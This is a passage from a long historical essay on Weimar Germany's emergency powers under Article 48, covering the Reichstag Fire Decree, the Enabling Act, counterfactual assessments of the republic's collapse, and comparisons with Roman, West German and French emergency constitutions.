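| Stated purpose | Restoring public safety and order | Restoring public safety and order | Defence against Communist violence |
| Rights suspended | All seven, until further notice | All seven, until further notice | All seven, until further notice |
| Holder of executive power | Army minister, who may delegate it to commanders | Army minister, who may delegate it and also controls the uniformed police | No transfer, but the Reich government may take over a Land's powers |
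| Custody rules of 1916 | Missing at first, added after three months | Missing | Missing |
| Special courts | If the holder of executive power asks | If the holder of executive power asks | None |
| End | February 1924 | 26 July 1932 | In force until the regime fell in 1945 |

The decree's main novelty was in paragraphs 2 and 3. If a Land failed to take the measures needed for public safety, the Reich government could "temporarily" exercise the Land's powers, and all Land and local authorities had to obey. Raithel and Strenge call this a double authorisation, because the cabinet both decided whether a Land had failed and then took it over. Until then, only the president could force a Land to do its duty, under paragraph 1 of Article 48.

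Earlier civilian emergencies had also depended on commissioners appointed for a particular district. The Reichstag Fire Decree created no such post, so there was no temporary office whose closure could mark the end of the emergency.

The army had no part in it either, although Blomberg told his commanders on 1 March that military support had originally been intended. By then the government hardly needed soldiers. It had controlled the Prussian police since Papen's takeover of Prussia, Nazis led the governments of six smaller Länder, and Göring had just made the SA an auxiliary police force.

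Paragraphs 4 and 5, given in full by German History in Documents and Images, set the penalties. Inciting people to disobey an order under the decree carried at least a month in prison or a fine of up to 15,000 marks, and disobedience that caused a death could be punished by death. Paragraph 5 replaced life imprisonment with death for treason, poisoning, arson, explosions, flooding and damage to railways. Courts could also impose death for plotting to kill a minister, armed rioting or taking political hostages. Much of the list came from the decrees of 1919 and 1923, and the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, asked for additions at the morning meeting.

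The decree was milder than its models in one respect, because it did not provide for special courts. The *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper, took this as a sign that independent judges would still correct the police. On 21 March the government created special courts, using a decree from October 1931 that Brüning had countersigned and nobody had repealed.

### The election and the takeover of the Länder

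On 3 March Göring's ministry told the Prussian police to use the decree against Communists and anyone who worked with them or supported their aims, even indirectly. The police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats and shut down their meetings and newspapers, while the Nazi campaign went on unhindered, according to German History in Documents and Images.

The exact number of people detained in the week before the election is hard to establish. Broszat estimated that around 25,000 people were taken into "protective custody", meaning detention without trial, in Prussia alone during March and April. An official count at the end of July still recorded almost 27,000 in custody across Germany.

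The Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote and needed Hugenberg's Nationalists for a majority. It is difficult to say how much the decree helped them, because the election was hardly free by then, but the brutality may also have put some voters off.

Some newspapers tried to hold the government to the decree's stated purpose. The *Vossische Zeitung* argued on 3 March that the decree did not cover measures with other political aims. This reading was reasonable, but the paper could not enforce it. Officials later used the decree against church groups and even opponents of vaccination.

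Frick had assured Bavaria's representative in Berlin that the decree was meant to avoid sending commissioners into the Länder. From the evening of the election, he sent them to every Land that the Nazis did not yet run, among them Hamburg, Hesse, Saxony, Württemberg and Baden. Bavaria was the last, on 9 March. SA men would march on public buildings and demand a change of government, and Frick would then declare that the Land could no longer guarantee order. Papen had needed a presidential decree to take over Prussia, but Frick could use the cabinet's general authority without asking Hindenburg again.

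### The Enabling Act

The new Reichstag met on 21 March, and two days later the cabinet asked it for the power to make laws. The legal basis for the Enabling Act was Article 76, the procedure for amending the constitution, although the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes Hitler as relying on the precedent of Article 48 to pass it.

Article 1 of the act let the cabinet pass national laws, including budgets and loans. Article 2 let those laws depart from the constitution, which the act of December 1923 had forbidden. The German text, in DGB Rechtsschutz's *Ermaechtigungsgesetz 1933*, only barred the cabinet from making laws about the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions, and gave the two chambers no veto. The English version in California State University, Stanislaus' *Nazi Enabling Act* suggests they had one, because it allows departures from the constitution "provided that the institutions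 of the Reichstag and Reichsrat have no objection".

The act also declared the president's rights "unaffected", but under Article 3 the chancellor, not the president, signed and published the cabinet's laws. This took away Hindenburg's part in lawmaking and his best opportunity to refuse a law.

Amending the constitution required two-thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. The Reichstag had 647 members, so 432 had to attend. The Social Democrats had 120 seats and the Communists 81. If both parties had stayed away, 446 deputies would have remained, and another fifteen absences would have prevented a vote. Before the vote, the majority therefore changed the rules of procedure so that deputies absent without an accepted excuse counted as present. Göring, who presided, decided which excuses to accept.

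None of the Communist deputies took part in the vote on the Enabling Act, because they were in prison, in hiding or abroad. Twenty-six Social Democrats were also missing, some of them in custody. SA and SS men lined the corridors of the Kroll Opera House, where the Reichstag met after the fire. Otto Wels spoke against the act for the Social Democrats, and all 94 of the party's deputies present voted no. Everyone else voted yes, and the act passed by 444 to 94.

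The act would have passed even if the Communists had not been excluded. Its 444 votes would still have been more than two-thirds if all 647 deputies had voted and the whole left had opposed it. The Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party cast the deciding votes. They had 92 seats between them, and if they had voted no, the act would have fallen a few votes short even with the Communists excluded.

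The Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, had asked Hitler to confirm his promises in writing, but the letter never came. Many in the party feared for Catholic civil servants and organisations, and had seen over the previous three weeks what the government could do under the February decree. The Social Democrats had faced a similar choice in December 1923, when deputies were not being arrested.

The Reichsrat approved the act unanimously, but by then the Länder it represented were under commissioners or Nazi governments. The historian Richard Evans therefore considers its vote irregular.

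### Renewal and the end of the presidency

Article 5 limited the act to four years, until 1 April 1937. The act would also lapse if another government replaced the "present" one. The act of October 1923 had a stricter rule and lapsed when one party left the coalition. Hitler's act stayed in force when Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933.

By the time the Enabling Act's term ran out, the Reichstag had no opposition members left to vote against renewing it. The cabinet had banned all parties except the Nazi Party on 14 July 1933, and from November the Reichstag consisted of Nazis and a few non-members elected on the party's list. It extended the act in 1937 and again in 1939. In May 1943 Hitler extended it himself by decree.

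The Enabling Act's protection of the president's rights lasted until August 1934. On 1 August, with Hindenburg dying, the cabinet passed a law merging his office with the chancellor's. Hindenburg died the next day, which left Hitler able both to declare an emergency and to use emergency powers. Under a constitutional amendment of December 1932, Erwin Bumke, the judge who had presided over the Prussian case, should have served as acting president until voters chose a new one. The cabinet could argue, however, that an act of January 1934 allowed it to make new constitutional law. About nine in ten votes in a plebiscite on 19 August approved the merger.

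### Fraenkel's claim about the February decree

Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, called the decree of 28 February, not the Enabling Act, the "constitutional charter of the Third Reich" in *The Dual State* (1941). He argued that two kinds of state coexisted in Nazi Germany. In one, courts still applied statutes and businesses could rely on contracts. In the other, the police did whatever they thought politically necessary, without legal limits. The police and the party decided what counted as political, so they could move any case from the first state to the second. Fraenkel traced this power to the decree, which had removed the rights that might have stopped them.

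Nazi lawyers preferred the Enabling Act as the regime's founding document. Ernst Rudolf Huber, a student of Carl Schmitt's, wrote in 1939 that the Weimar constitution had ended with Hitler's appointment and that the new order rested above all on the act. Raithel and Strenge do not sympathize with Huber, but they find labels like Fraenkel's somewhat problematic because such labels play down the act.

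Fraenkel is right about what happened to the regime's opponents. The decree, not the cabinet's power to make laws, allowed the Gestapo, the secret police, to imprison them without trial. It is less clear that the police continued to need the decree. By 1940 police headquarters cited it less and less, and justified its own unlimited powers mainly by a general mission to rebuild the state. The Enabling Act let the cabinet make permanent law and freed it from the president and the Reichstag, which the decree alone could not do.

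### Why the division of powers did not help

In February 1933, the roles of declaring an emergency and using the emergency powers were formally more separate than they had been under Ebert. Hindenburg declared the emergency by signing the decree, and Hitler's cabinet and the Land authorities used the powers. In March a third body, the Reichstag, granted the cabinet its lawmaking power by the majority that the constitution required. The usual lesson from 1933 is that one body should not hold both roles, but the formal division that existed then did not provide protection.

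President Hindenburg, who declared the emergency, depended on the cabinet that would use the emergency powers. The cabinet drafted the decree, and Hitler, Frick and Gürtner countersigned it. The case for an emergency was based on Göring's account of the fire and of papers that he claimed the police had found at Communist headquarters. Hindenburg had no investigators of his own, and he signed within hours. The cabinet didn't need his signature again to act under the decree, because he had agreed to let it decide for itself when a Land had failed to restore order.

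In practice, nobody outside the government could end the emergency. Until 21 March there was no Reichstag to demand it. After that, the governing parties held 340 of the 647 seats, enough to defeat any motion to annul the decree. Hindenburg could revoke it in theory, but he would first have had to dismiss Hitler or find a minister willing to countersign. The decree had no end date that would have forced him to reconsider it.

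No court had to review the alleged Communist danger either, and the Reichstag Fire Decree removed the legal remedies against press bans that the decree of 4 February had left in place. The last safeguard was the Reichstag's right to reject the Enabling Act, but deputies had to vote in a hall full of armed men, with some of their colleagues already in prison.

Hindenburg did not approve everything the cabinet wanted, so Papen's proposal might have made a difference. He refused once, when Hitler and Frick wanted van der Lubbe executed for the fire. Arson had carried a life sentence at most on the night of the fire, and Hindenburg objected to an emergency decree that would apply the death penalty retroactively. By 15 March the cabinet knew that he would not sign one. The Enabling Act took effect nine days later. On 29 March the cabinet used it to pass the retroactive penalty as a law, which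 did not need the president's signature, and van der Lubbe was beheaded the following January.

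## How much of the collapse Article 48 explains

Explanations of the republic's collapse differ mostly over what would have happened under other rules. The American political scientists Frederick Watkins, in 1939, and Clinton Rossiter, in 1948, blamed much of the collapse on the design of the emergency power. If the president could pass the budget by decree, the parties had little reason to make painful compromises, and he had little reason to seek a majority in the Reichstag. In 2005, Cindy Skach put more weight on the divided executive. Voters elected the president, but the chancellor needed the Reichstag's support, and when neither man had a majority there, the president was tempted to govern alone.

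Bracher and Mommsen put more of the blame on people. As Dyzenhaus summarises them, opponents of parliamentary democracy destroyed the republic by exploiting structural faults that would not have destroyed it on their own. Dyzenhaus thinks most historians agree, though he calls the point controversial. He admits that he relied heavily on Brecht and the historian Erich Eyck, both committed democrats who had witnessed the events. He also admits that a writer can easily pick the histories that suit his conclusion.

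A third view is that the depression and the growth of the extreme parties would have broken any constitution. Economic historians have argued since about 1980 over whether Brüning had any alternative to cutting spending. If he had none, a cabinet with a parliamentary majority would have had to make much the same cuts.

Watkins and Bracher can both be right, since the article could be flawed even if only hostile people exploited the flaw. Ebert's presidency shows that the article alone was not enough to end the republic. But Ebert also had a Reichstag that could assemble a two-thirds majority in a crisis, so comparing him with Hindenburg does not separate the effect of the president's character from that of the parties' strength.

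### What the seats allowed

The best evidence for the third view is the election of July 1932. The Nazis and Communists won more than half the seats, so no rule about decrees or dissolution could have produced a government of democrats from that Reichstag. The same argument does not apply to the two Reichstags before it, where the official election results show that the two parties together held less than half the seats.

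| Reichstag elected in | All seats | Nazis and Communists | Everyone else | Majority | Two-thirds, if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 491 | 66 | 425 | 246 | 328 |
| September 1930 | 577 | 184 | 393 | 289 | 385 |
| July 1932 | 608 | 319 | 289 | 305 | 406 |
| November 1932 | 584 | 296 | 288 | 293 | 390 |

The parties other than the Nazis and Communists included Hugenberg's Nationalists, who did not want parliamentary government either. Without the Nationalists' 41 seats, the remaining parties still held 352, a majority, in the Reichstag elected in September 1930. Most of that majority voted together to keep Brüning's decrees in force. The strength of the extreme parties can therefore explain why nobody could form a democratic government after July 1932, but not why presidential government began in March 1930.

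The July 1932 election also followed two years of government by decree. If the decrees helped drive voters to the Nazis, the lack of a majority was partly an effect of Article 48.

### Brüning's cuts and the Nazi vote

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing this, by examining whether the Nazis gained more where Brüning's spending cuts and tax rises hit harder. Between 1930 and 1932 the Reich cut its spending by 14 per cent in real terms and the Länder cut theirs by 8 per cent. The Reich government imposed many of the cuts nationwide, but cities that depended heavily on national transfers lost more than those that raised most of their own money.

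The study's main sample covers 98 cities with more than 50,000 inhabitants and the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. It compares each city with itself over time and allows for unemployment and building activity. Effects are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely figures typically vary. When a city's spending was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi share of the vote was 0.42 standard deviations lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.68. The study also compares September 1930 with March 1933 in 1,024 districts with tax data. There, a rise of one standard deviation in the average income tax rate went with a Nazi share 0.16 standard deviations higher.

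A city might have cut spending because its economy was collapsing, and the collapse could have turned voters to the Nazis without any cuts. To deal with this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues predicted each city's cuts from its dependence on national transfers in 1929, before the cuts began. This produced somewhat larger but much less precise estimates of the effects. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of Land borders, which had similar economies but different fiscal policies. The Nazis again did better where policy was harsher.

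These checks separate the effect of the cuts from that of the slump fairly well, but they can't isolate the effect of imposing the cuts by decree. Every city was subject to the same Article 48, so the figures can't show whether voters would have minded the cuts less if the Reichstag had passed them. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, whom they quote, thought that imposing cuts by decree did nothing to strengthen the constitution's legitimacy. That is plausible, but Papen used the same article to hand out tax vouchers in September 1932, and the Nazi share of the vote fell from 37.3 to 33.1 per cent in November. The economy was improving by then and reparations had in effect ended, so it is hard to say how much his decrees contributed to the fall.

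The sample starts with the election of September 1930, so it cannot explain the Nazis' first large gain, from under 3 per cent of the vote to 18.3. Most of the cuts came after that election. The results for wage taxes are also weak, because the effect almost vanishes without the election of March 1933, which was hardly free. Comparing places can show where the Nazis gained more, but not how many votes they would have won without the cuts. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues themselves treat austerity as one of several factors, along with antisemitism, the banking collapse and radio propaganda.

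Germany would have faced some spending cuts or tax rises under any constitution, because the Reich, the Länder and the cities could not borrow abroad after 1930. Article 48 probably affected who bore them. Cuts to health and welfare had by far the strongest link with the Nazi vote, and the Social Democrats would have defended those budgets hardest if Brüning had needed their votes to pass a law.

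### The same article without dissolution

Brecht's diagnosis points towards keeping Article 48 but forbidding the president to dissolve the Reichstag while a decree was in force. The framers had no foreign model for such a rule. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that no emergency clause written before 1950 expressly banned dissolution, and even in 2017 only 15 per cent did.

Under the rule, the Reichstag's annulment of Brüning's decrees in July 1930 would have stood. Hindenburg could have reissued them, but the Reichstag could have annulled them again without risking an election. Brüning would have had to win over eight more deputies or resign. A deal for eight votes is plausible, especially since part of Hugenberg's party already supported him.

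The Reichstag elected in 1928, with its 12 Nazis, might then have stayed in office through the banking crisis. But its four-year term would have ended in the spring of 1932, with the next election due by about July, when the real one was held. The Nazis might have done just as well in it. Output fell by 8 per cent between 1931 and 1932 and grew by 6 per cent over the following year, so the election would have come about a year too early for the old Reichstag's parties to benefit from the recovery.

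The same ban on dissolution would have had a different effect in September 1932. The Reichstag could have annulled Papen's decree and voted him out, but the deputies who opposed him could not have agreed on a successor. Hindenburg would have had to choose between a coalition of the Nazis and the Catholic parties, which together had a majority, and a military government with no legal basis. Dissolution kept Papen in office, which may have delayed Hitler's appointment by a few months. Such a ban helps if the parties can still bargain with the government or each other, as they could in 1930.

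### No Article 48 in 1923

The absence of Article 48 would probably have mattered most in the autumn of 1923, because no statute could have passed as quickly as Ebert's declaration of 26 September. But neither the Rentenbank nor the defeat of Hitler's march depended on the article. The Reichstag could probably have passed an emergency law within days or weeks, judging by how quickly it legislated after Rathenau's murder.

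Even a short delay would have been dangerous while nobody knew whom the army would obey. But the article also gave Seeckt a lawful way to take charge. Without it he would have had to remain subordinate to the cabinet or break the law openly, and historians can only guess which he would have chosen.

Without the threat of rule by decree that persuaded Bernstein, the Social Democrats could also have held out for the enabling act of December 1923 to include the protections on working hours and pensions that they had won in October.

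These events make a good case for a fast emergency power, but a weaker one for a power as broad as Article 48. If decrees had lapsed after a month unless the Reichstag renewed them, Ebert could still have acted on 26 September and on the night of 8 November. But he would have needed the Reichstag's agreement to keep Seeckt in charge all winter, and he would have had to defend removing Saxony's elected government to deputies who could still refuse to renew his powers.

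### No Article 48 in 1930

In March 1930 Germany faced no uprising or bank run. Hindenburg could offer Brüning a cabinet without the Social Democrats because he could also offer him emergency decrees under Article 48. Without the article, Hindenburg would have had to choose among another coalition like Hermann Müller's, a minority cabinet that sought votes for each bill, and an early election.

Watkins and Rossiter's argument is strongest here. The coalition parties could risk breaking up over unemployment insurance because someone would still pass a budget afterwards. It is uncertain how much this influenced party leaders in March. The deputies' votes in July are poor evidence of what they would have done without Article 48, because most must have expected the taxes to come by decree however they voted. They might have voted differently if public employees' salaries had depended on the result.

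The parties might also have failed to agree, and an early election could have produced much the same Reichstag as the actual election of September 1930 did. The 352 deputies outside the Nazi, Communist and Nationalist parties could have passed ordinary laws. But voting for a pay cut is harder than letting a decree stand, and the Social Democrats might have refused to vote for one.

An enabling act on the model of 1923 would have been harder still. In a full house it needed 385 votes, so Hugenberg's Nationalists would have had to agree. The moderate parties held 352 seats, the same number as in the Reichstag elected in 1928, when that was more than two-thirds of the house. The number of seats depended on how many people voted, so higher turnout in 1930 added 86. The Reichstag that Hindenburg dissolved in July 1930 was the last in which the moderate parties could have given a cabinet temporary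 legislative powers, as they did under Stresemann and Marx, though they would first have had to agree on a cabinet, which they had just failed to do.

The banking crisis of July 1931 is the best argument for keeping some version of Article 48. The Reichstag had adjourned until October. Its deputies might not have adjourned for so long if no one else could make law, but they would still have needed time to meet and vote.

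A weak government with a majority, or at least one that negotiated support for each law, therefore seems more likely in 1930 than immediate collapse. It is unclear whether it would have survived the following summer.

### Evidence from other countries

Germany is only one case, but studies of many countries are also hard to interpret, mainly because governments declare emergencies when things are already going badly. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the most likely triggers are major government crises, riots and revolutions. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil during an economic crisis. If democracy then declines, either the crisis or the emergency powers could be responsible.

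Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four democracies in a hundred would otherwise have eroded, seven would under a state of emergency. The previous year's edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. They compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker, and the correlation they found is consistent with either.

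The cause of the emergency seems to matter. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found that democratic institutions deteriorated after emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after terrorist attacks, and improved on most measures after natural disasters. If emergency powers alone did the harm, one would expect some harm whatever the cause. But the improvement after natural disasters is hard to reconcile with *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, which reports that repeated natural disasters make democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, mainly because of emergency measures.

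Natural disasters are still useful for this question because governments don't cause earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, one for each year in which a country had a serious disaster. They scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and on what it gained by doing so, such as the power to suspend rights, censor the press or dissolve parliament. Article 48 and the articles around it would have scored high on both.

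They found that, for disasters affecting similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the government greater powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. In the worst disasters, governments with greater powers also violated basic rights, such as freedom from torture, more often. One of their estimates, that 15 per cent of the people affected by earthquakes, floods and similar disasters die where an emergency is easiest to declare, seems too high to take literally.

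This design does the most to separate the effects of emergency powers from those of the crisis. But the results were much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. Powers that nobody has activated are unlikely to cause deaths, so the scores may partly reflect something else about the countries that write such constitutions. Findings about floods also may not apply to a budget deficit or street fighting between parties.

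The pandemic was another shock that hit nearly every country at about the same time. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk of a government acting unlawfully during an emergency. Oddly, so did a better rule of law. One problem with counting unlawful emergencies is that strict rules are easier to break. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, and found that unlawful declarations were more common where a second chamber had to approve. By this standard many of Hindenburg's decrees would look unobjectionable, because Article 48 set so few conditions for him to breach.

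### The article's share of the blame

The studies of other countries give reason to suspect that broad emergency powers do harm during political conflict. They cannot quantify how much of Weimar's collapse Article 48 explains, because a depression, a president hostile to parliament and an unusually broad emergency power came together there in the same few years.

The order of events in Germany is better evidence. Article 48 did not cause the depression, and nobody has shown that voters turned to the Nazis because laws were issued as decrees. But it allowed Hindenburg to appoint a cabinet without a majority while a majority was still possible, and, combined with the power to dissolve the Reichstag, it allowed Papen to govern against almost all of its members. It probably mattered most in 1930, when it meant that the parties and the president did not have to agree. Even a better article could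 not have produced a democratic majority after July 1932, though it could have limited what a chancellor did.

Such limits would still have been worth having in February 1933. The arrests began before Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, so some of the terror would have happened under any constitution. But without the power to suspend rights by decree, Hitler could not have lawfully held opponents without trial until the Enabling Act passed. He would have had to seek the Centre Party's votes for that act before his government had shown the party what such detention meant.

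## Constitutions that divide the declaring from the using: Rome, West Germany and France

Clinton Rossiter criticized Article 48 but still thought democracies needed emergency powers. According to *Executives in Crisis* (Johnson, 2020), he questioned whether a constitutional democracy could survive without a properly structured emergency system, which he called a constitutional dictatorship. His 1948 book, *Constitutional Dictatorship*, ends with eleven rules for such a system. The best known is that the people who will hold the emergency powers must never be the ones who decide to begin the emergency. He applied the same rule to ending it, and he wanted the arrangements for doing so settled in advance.

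Article 48 broke the rule that whoever declares an emergency should not also use the emergency powers. In February 1933 Hindenburg declared the emergency and Hitler's cabinet used the powers, but that division protected nobody. Dividing the roles helps only if the person who declares the emergency can refuse to do so, and Rome, West Germany and France differ a good deal in who can refuse a declaration, and to whom.

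### The Roman dictator

The Roman Republic had two chief magistrates, the consuls, who served one-year terms. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that they appoint a dictator. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, explains that the consuls sometimes made the appointment together and sometimes drew lots for it, but a consul could never appoint himself. The dictator served at most six months, and nobody could renew his term.

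These rules gave the consuls a good reason to refuse to appoint a dictator, who would outrank them for up to half of their year in office. The dictator had wide military and police powers, including the power of life and death. But he depended on the Senate for money, could not judge civil cases and had no authority to start an offensive war.

Ackerman, relying on Rossiter, counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and reports that none stayed beyond six months or used his powers to name a successor. There may have been unrecorded exceptions, since much of what we know about the early dictators comes from Livy, who wrote nearly two centuries after the last of them. Some dictators also held the office only for a ceremony or another minor task, so they had little temptation to stay.

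After 202 BC Rome appointed no dictator for 120 years. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, when he had just won a civil war and his army controlled the city. Both consuls were dead, so nobody could appoint him in the old way. Instead, the popular assembly passed a law, proposed by an interim magistrate, that made Sulla dictator with no time limit, to write laws and put the state in order. He resigned voluntarily within three years.

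Julius Caesar became dictator in 49 BC, after the consuls had fled from him. A praetor, a magistrate of lower rank, named him under a special law. Caesar gave up the dictatorship after eleven days, after holding elections that made him consul. He took the office again for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC. Senators murdered him that March, and Mark Antony then passed a law abolishing the dictatorship.

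Neither man needed to defy the six-month rule, because each got a new legal basis for his power from people who were in no position to refuse. The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act under similar pressure, with armed men in the corridors. The Roman limits had worked while there were consuls who could refuse and soldiers went home after a campaign, but by Sulla's time many soldiers depended on their commander for land and pay.

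Ackerman admires the Roman design but does not think it would work now. Modern democracies choose experienced politicians for the highest office, and it would be odd to push a Winston Churchill aside when a war begins. This is a good argument against bringing in a new leader for the emergency, but it does not rule out keeping the leader and letting somebody else declare the emergency, as West Germany chose to do.

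### West Germany's state of defence

The Basic Law, the West German constitution of 1949, at first had no rules for an armed attack. The western Allies kept emergency powers to protect their troops there, and would give them up only once West Germany had passed emergency laws. The Bundestag, the elected parliament, passed them on 30 May 1968, after years of protest by opponents who pointed to Article 48. The Free Democrats voted against the amendments, as did 54 members of the governing coalition.

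If an armed attack happens or is about to happen, the federal government can apply for a state of defence. The Bundestag declares it by two-thirds of the votes cast, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, must consent. The chancellor then takes command of the armed forces under Article 115b of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012). The Bundestag elects the chancellor and can replace him, so it does not depend on him for its position when it decides whether to declare a state of defence.

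If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a joint committee takes its place. Two thirds of its members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and one third from the Bundesrat. Government ministers may not belong to it. The committee can declare the state of defence by a two-thirds vote and then make laws, but it cannot amend the Basic Law. If an attack begins before anyone can vote, the state of defence starts automatically.

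The committee is probably the weakest part of the design, because its own 48 members decide, again by two-thirds, whether parliament is unable to meet and they should take over its work. The Bundestag can repeal the committee's laws afterwards, with the Bundesrat's consent.

Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, and if its term runs out it stays in office until six months after the emergency. Since 1976 an outgoing Bundestag has kept its powers until the new one meets, even outside a state of defence. This closes the Weimar gap of up to ninety days in which no Reichstag could annul a decree.

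The emergency powers are also narrower. Ackerman points out that the authorities may hold a person for up to four days without a judge and take property without the usual compensation, but they cannot suspend basic rights wholesale. The Federal Constitutional Court keeps its full status and functions. Kelsen had complained in 1932 that Germany lacked a court of this kind.

Ackerman objects that a state of defence has no end date and can last until both chambers vote to end it. They can do so by an ordinary majority, and the Basic Law obliges them to once the danger has passed. But just over a third of the Bundestag can prevent a state of defence, while ending one takes a majority. An opposition that doubts the government's evidence therefore has far more influence before the declaration than after it.

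A state of defence would not have covered Brüning's budget deficit, the street fighting of 1932 or the Reichstag fire, since none of them was an attack from outside. The Basic Law has separate and weaker powers for such cases:

- Under Article 91, the federal government can take command of a Land's police if the Land is unwilling or unable to deal with a threat to the democratic order. It makes this decision alone, so here the declarer and the wielder are the same. But it cannot dismiss the Land's ministers, as Papen did in Prussia, and the Bundesrat can end the arrangement at any time.
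- Under Article 81, a chancellor who has lost a vote of confidence can get bills past a hostile Bundestag if the federal president and the Bundesrat agree. This lasts for six months, and a chancellor can use it only once. Brüning relied on decrees for 22 months.

This resembles the graded scheme that Erwin Jacobi proposed at Jena in 1924. The West German version can be judged only by its text, because Germany has never declared a state of defence or used Article 81. Nobody knows whether a frightened parliament would ever refuse a chancellor the two-thirds majority, or whether the joint committee could assemble during an attack.

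### France's Article 16

Charles de Gaulle's 1958 constitution, by contrast, lets the president both declare an emergency and use the emergency powers. Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)* (1958) sets two conditions in Article 16. The institutions of the republic, the nation's independence, its territory or its international commitments must be under serious and immediate threat, and the normal working of the constitutional authorities must have been interrupted. The president can then take whatever measures the circumstances require. He must first consult the prime minister, the presidents of both houses and the Constitutional Council, but none of them can stop him. Article 19 also lets him act without a minister's countersignature, which Hindenburg needed.

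The conditions look stricter than Article 48's "seriously disturbed or threatened", though Ackerman doubts that they would restrain a determined president. While the constitution was still a draft, a justice ministry working group suggested that a general strike might qualify. A partial disruption of government also seems to be enough, because the same article provides for parliament to go on sitting.

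Parliament sits throughout the emergency, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly, its directly elected house. Even in normal times, Article 12 forbids a second dissolution within a year of the election that follows the first, and the new Assembly must meet within about eight weeks of the dissolution. Papen could not have ruled by repeated dissolution under these rules. But Article 16 gives parliament no right to annul the president's measures. The Reichstag had that right, though the president could dissolve it for using it. French deputies can do little about the measures short of removing the president from office.

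De Gaulle is the only president to have used the article. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, two days after four retired generals began a revolt in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September, and some of his measures stayed in force until July 1962. These included longer detention before charge and a special military court.

Parliament met that summer as the article required, but de Gaulle held that it could not pass laws on farming outside its ordinary session, and the Assembly's president refused to accept a motion of censure in September. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in March 1962 that it could not review the decision to invoke Article 16. Ackerman thinks invoking the article was an appropriate response to the revolt, but that its text leaves ample room for a president to keep the powers too long. The length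 of the emergency supports this criticism, since it lasted five months and the revolt lasted only a few days.

Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic* (1958) gives an earlier text, which has no later check on whether the emergency still exists. Parliament added one in a revision passed on 21 July 2008, the date given in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution of 4 October 1958* (1958). After thirty days, sixty deputies, sixty senators or the president of either house can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. After sixty days the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it can do so again at any time afterwards.

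Had the 2008 review rules applied in 1961, sixty deputies could have gone to the Council from late May, and the Council would have had to review the emergency powers on its own initiative in late June, three months before de Gaulle gave them up. It is uncertain whether he would have had to obey. The English translation calls the Council's finding a "decision", but the French word is *avis*, an opinion, and the article does not provide for the powers to lapse if that opinion goes against the president. A public finding that the emergency was over would still make it much harder for a president to claim otherwise, and would give parliament grounds to remove him.

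Johnson lists France under de Gaulle, Weimar Germany and India under Indira Gandhi as countries where emergency powers let a dictatorial regime take over, at least temporarily. He concludes that a constitution is safer without an emergency clause, provided its leaders respect informal limits. But he chose the three countries partly for their dictatorial outcome, so they cannot show how often presidents abuse such clauses. France is also his weakest example, since de Gaulle gave the powers back while parliament was still sitting.

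### The four designs compared

| | Weimar, Article 48 | Rome before Sulla | West Germany, state of defence | France, Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Reich president, with a minister's signature | A consul, at the Senate's request | Bundestag by two-thirds, with the Bundesrat's consent | President, after consultation |
| Who wields | Reich president and those he authorises | The dictator, whom a consul has named | Federal government, with the chancellor in command of the army | President |
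| Who ends | President, or Reichstag by simple majority | Expires after six months | Bundestag by majority, with the Bundesrat's consent | President |
| Who reviews | Staatsgerichtshof, only in disputes with a Land | Nobody during the term | Federal Constitutional Court | Constitutional Council after 30 and 60 days, since 2008 |
| Can parliament be dissolved? | Yes | No, the Senate was permanent | No | No |

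Of the four constitutions, only Rome's set a date on which the emergency powers ended automatically. In the other three, someone must act to end the emergency, and in France that person is the president, who holds the powers. All except Weimar protected the assembly meant to oversee the powers, though the French assembly can do the least with that protection.

### Roman and legislative models

In 2004, the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino classified emergency powers by their source. In their Roman model, the constitution provides special powers for a crisis, and another body appoints a dictator to use them. The powers exist only to restore the old order, so the dictator may not change the constitution he is defending. Weimar and France kept special constitutional powers but dropped the requirement that another body appoint the person who uses them.

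In the legislative model, parliament responds to a crisis by passing an ordinary statute that temporarily gives the government extra powers. As *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* summarises the argument, parliament is then supposed to monitor how the government uses these powers and investigate abuses, and it can extend or withdraw the powers. Independent commissions, for example, check how British governments apply anti-terror laws. Article 48 does not fit this model, but the enabling acts of 1923 do, except that they needed a two-thirds majority.

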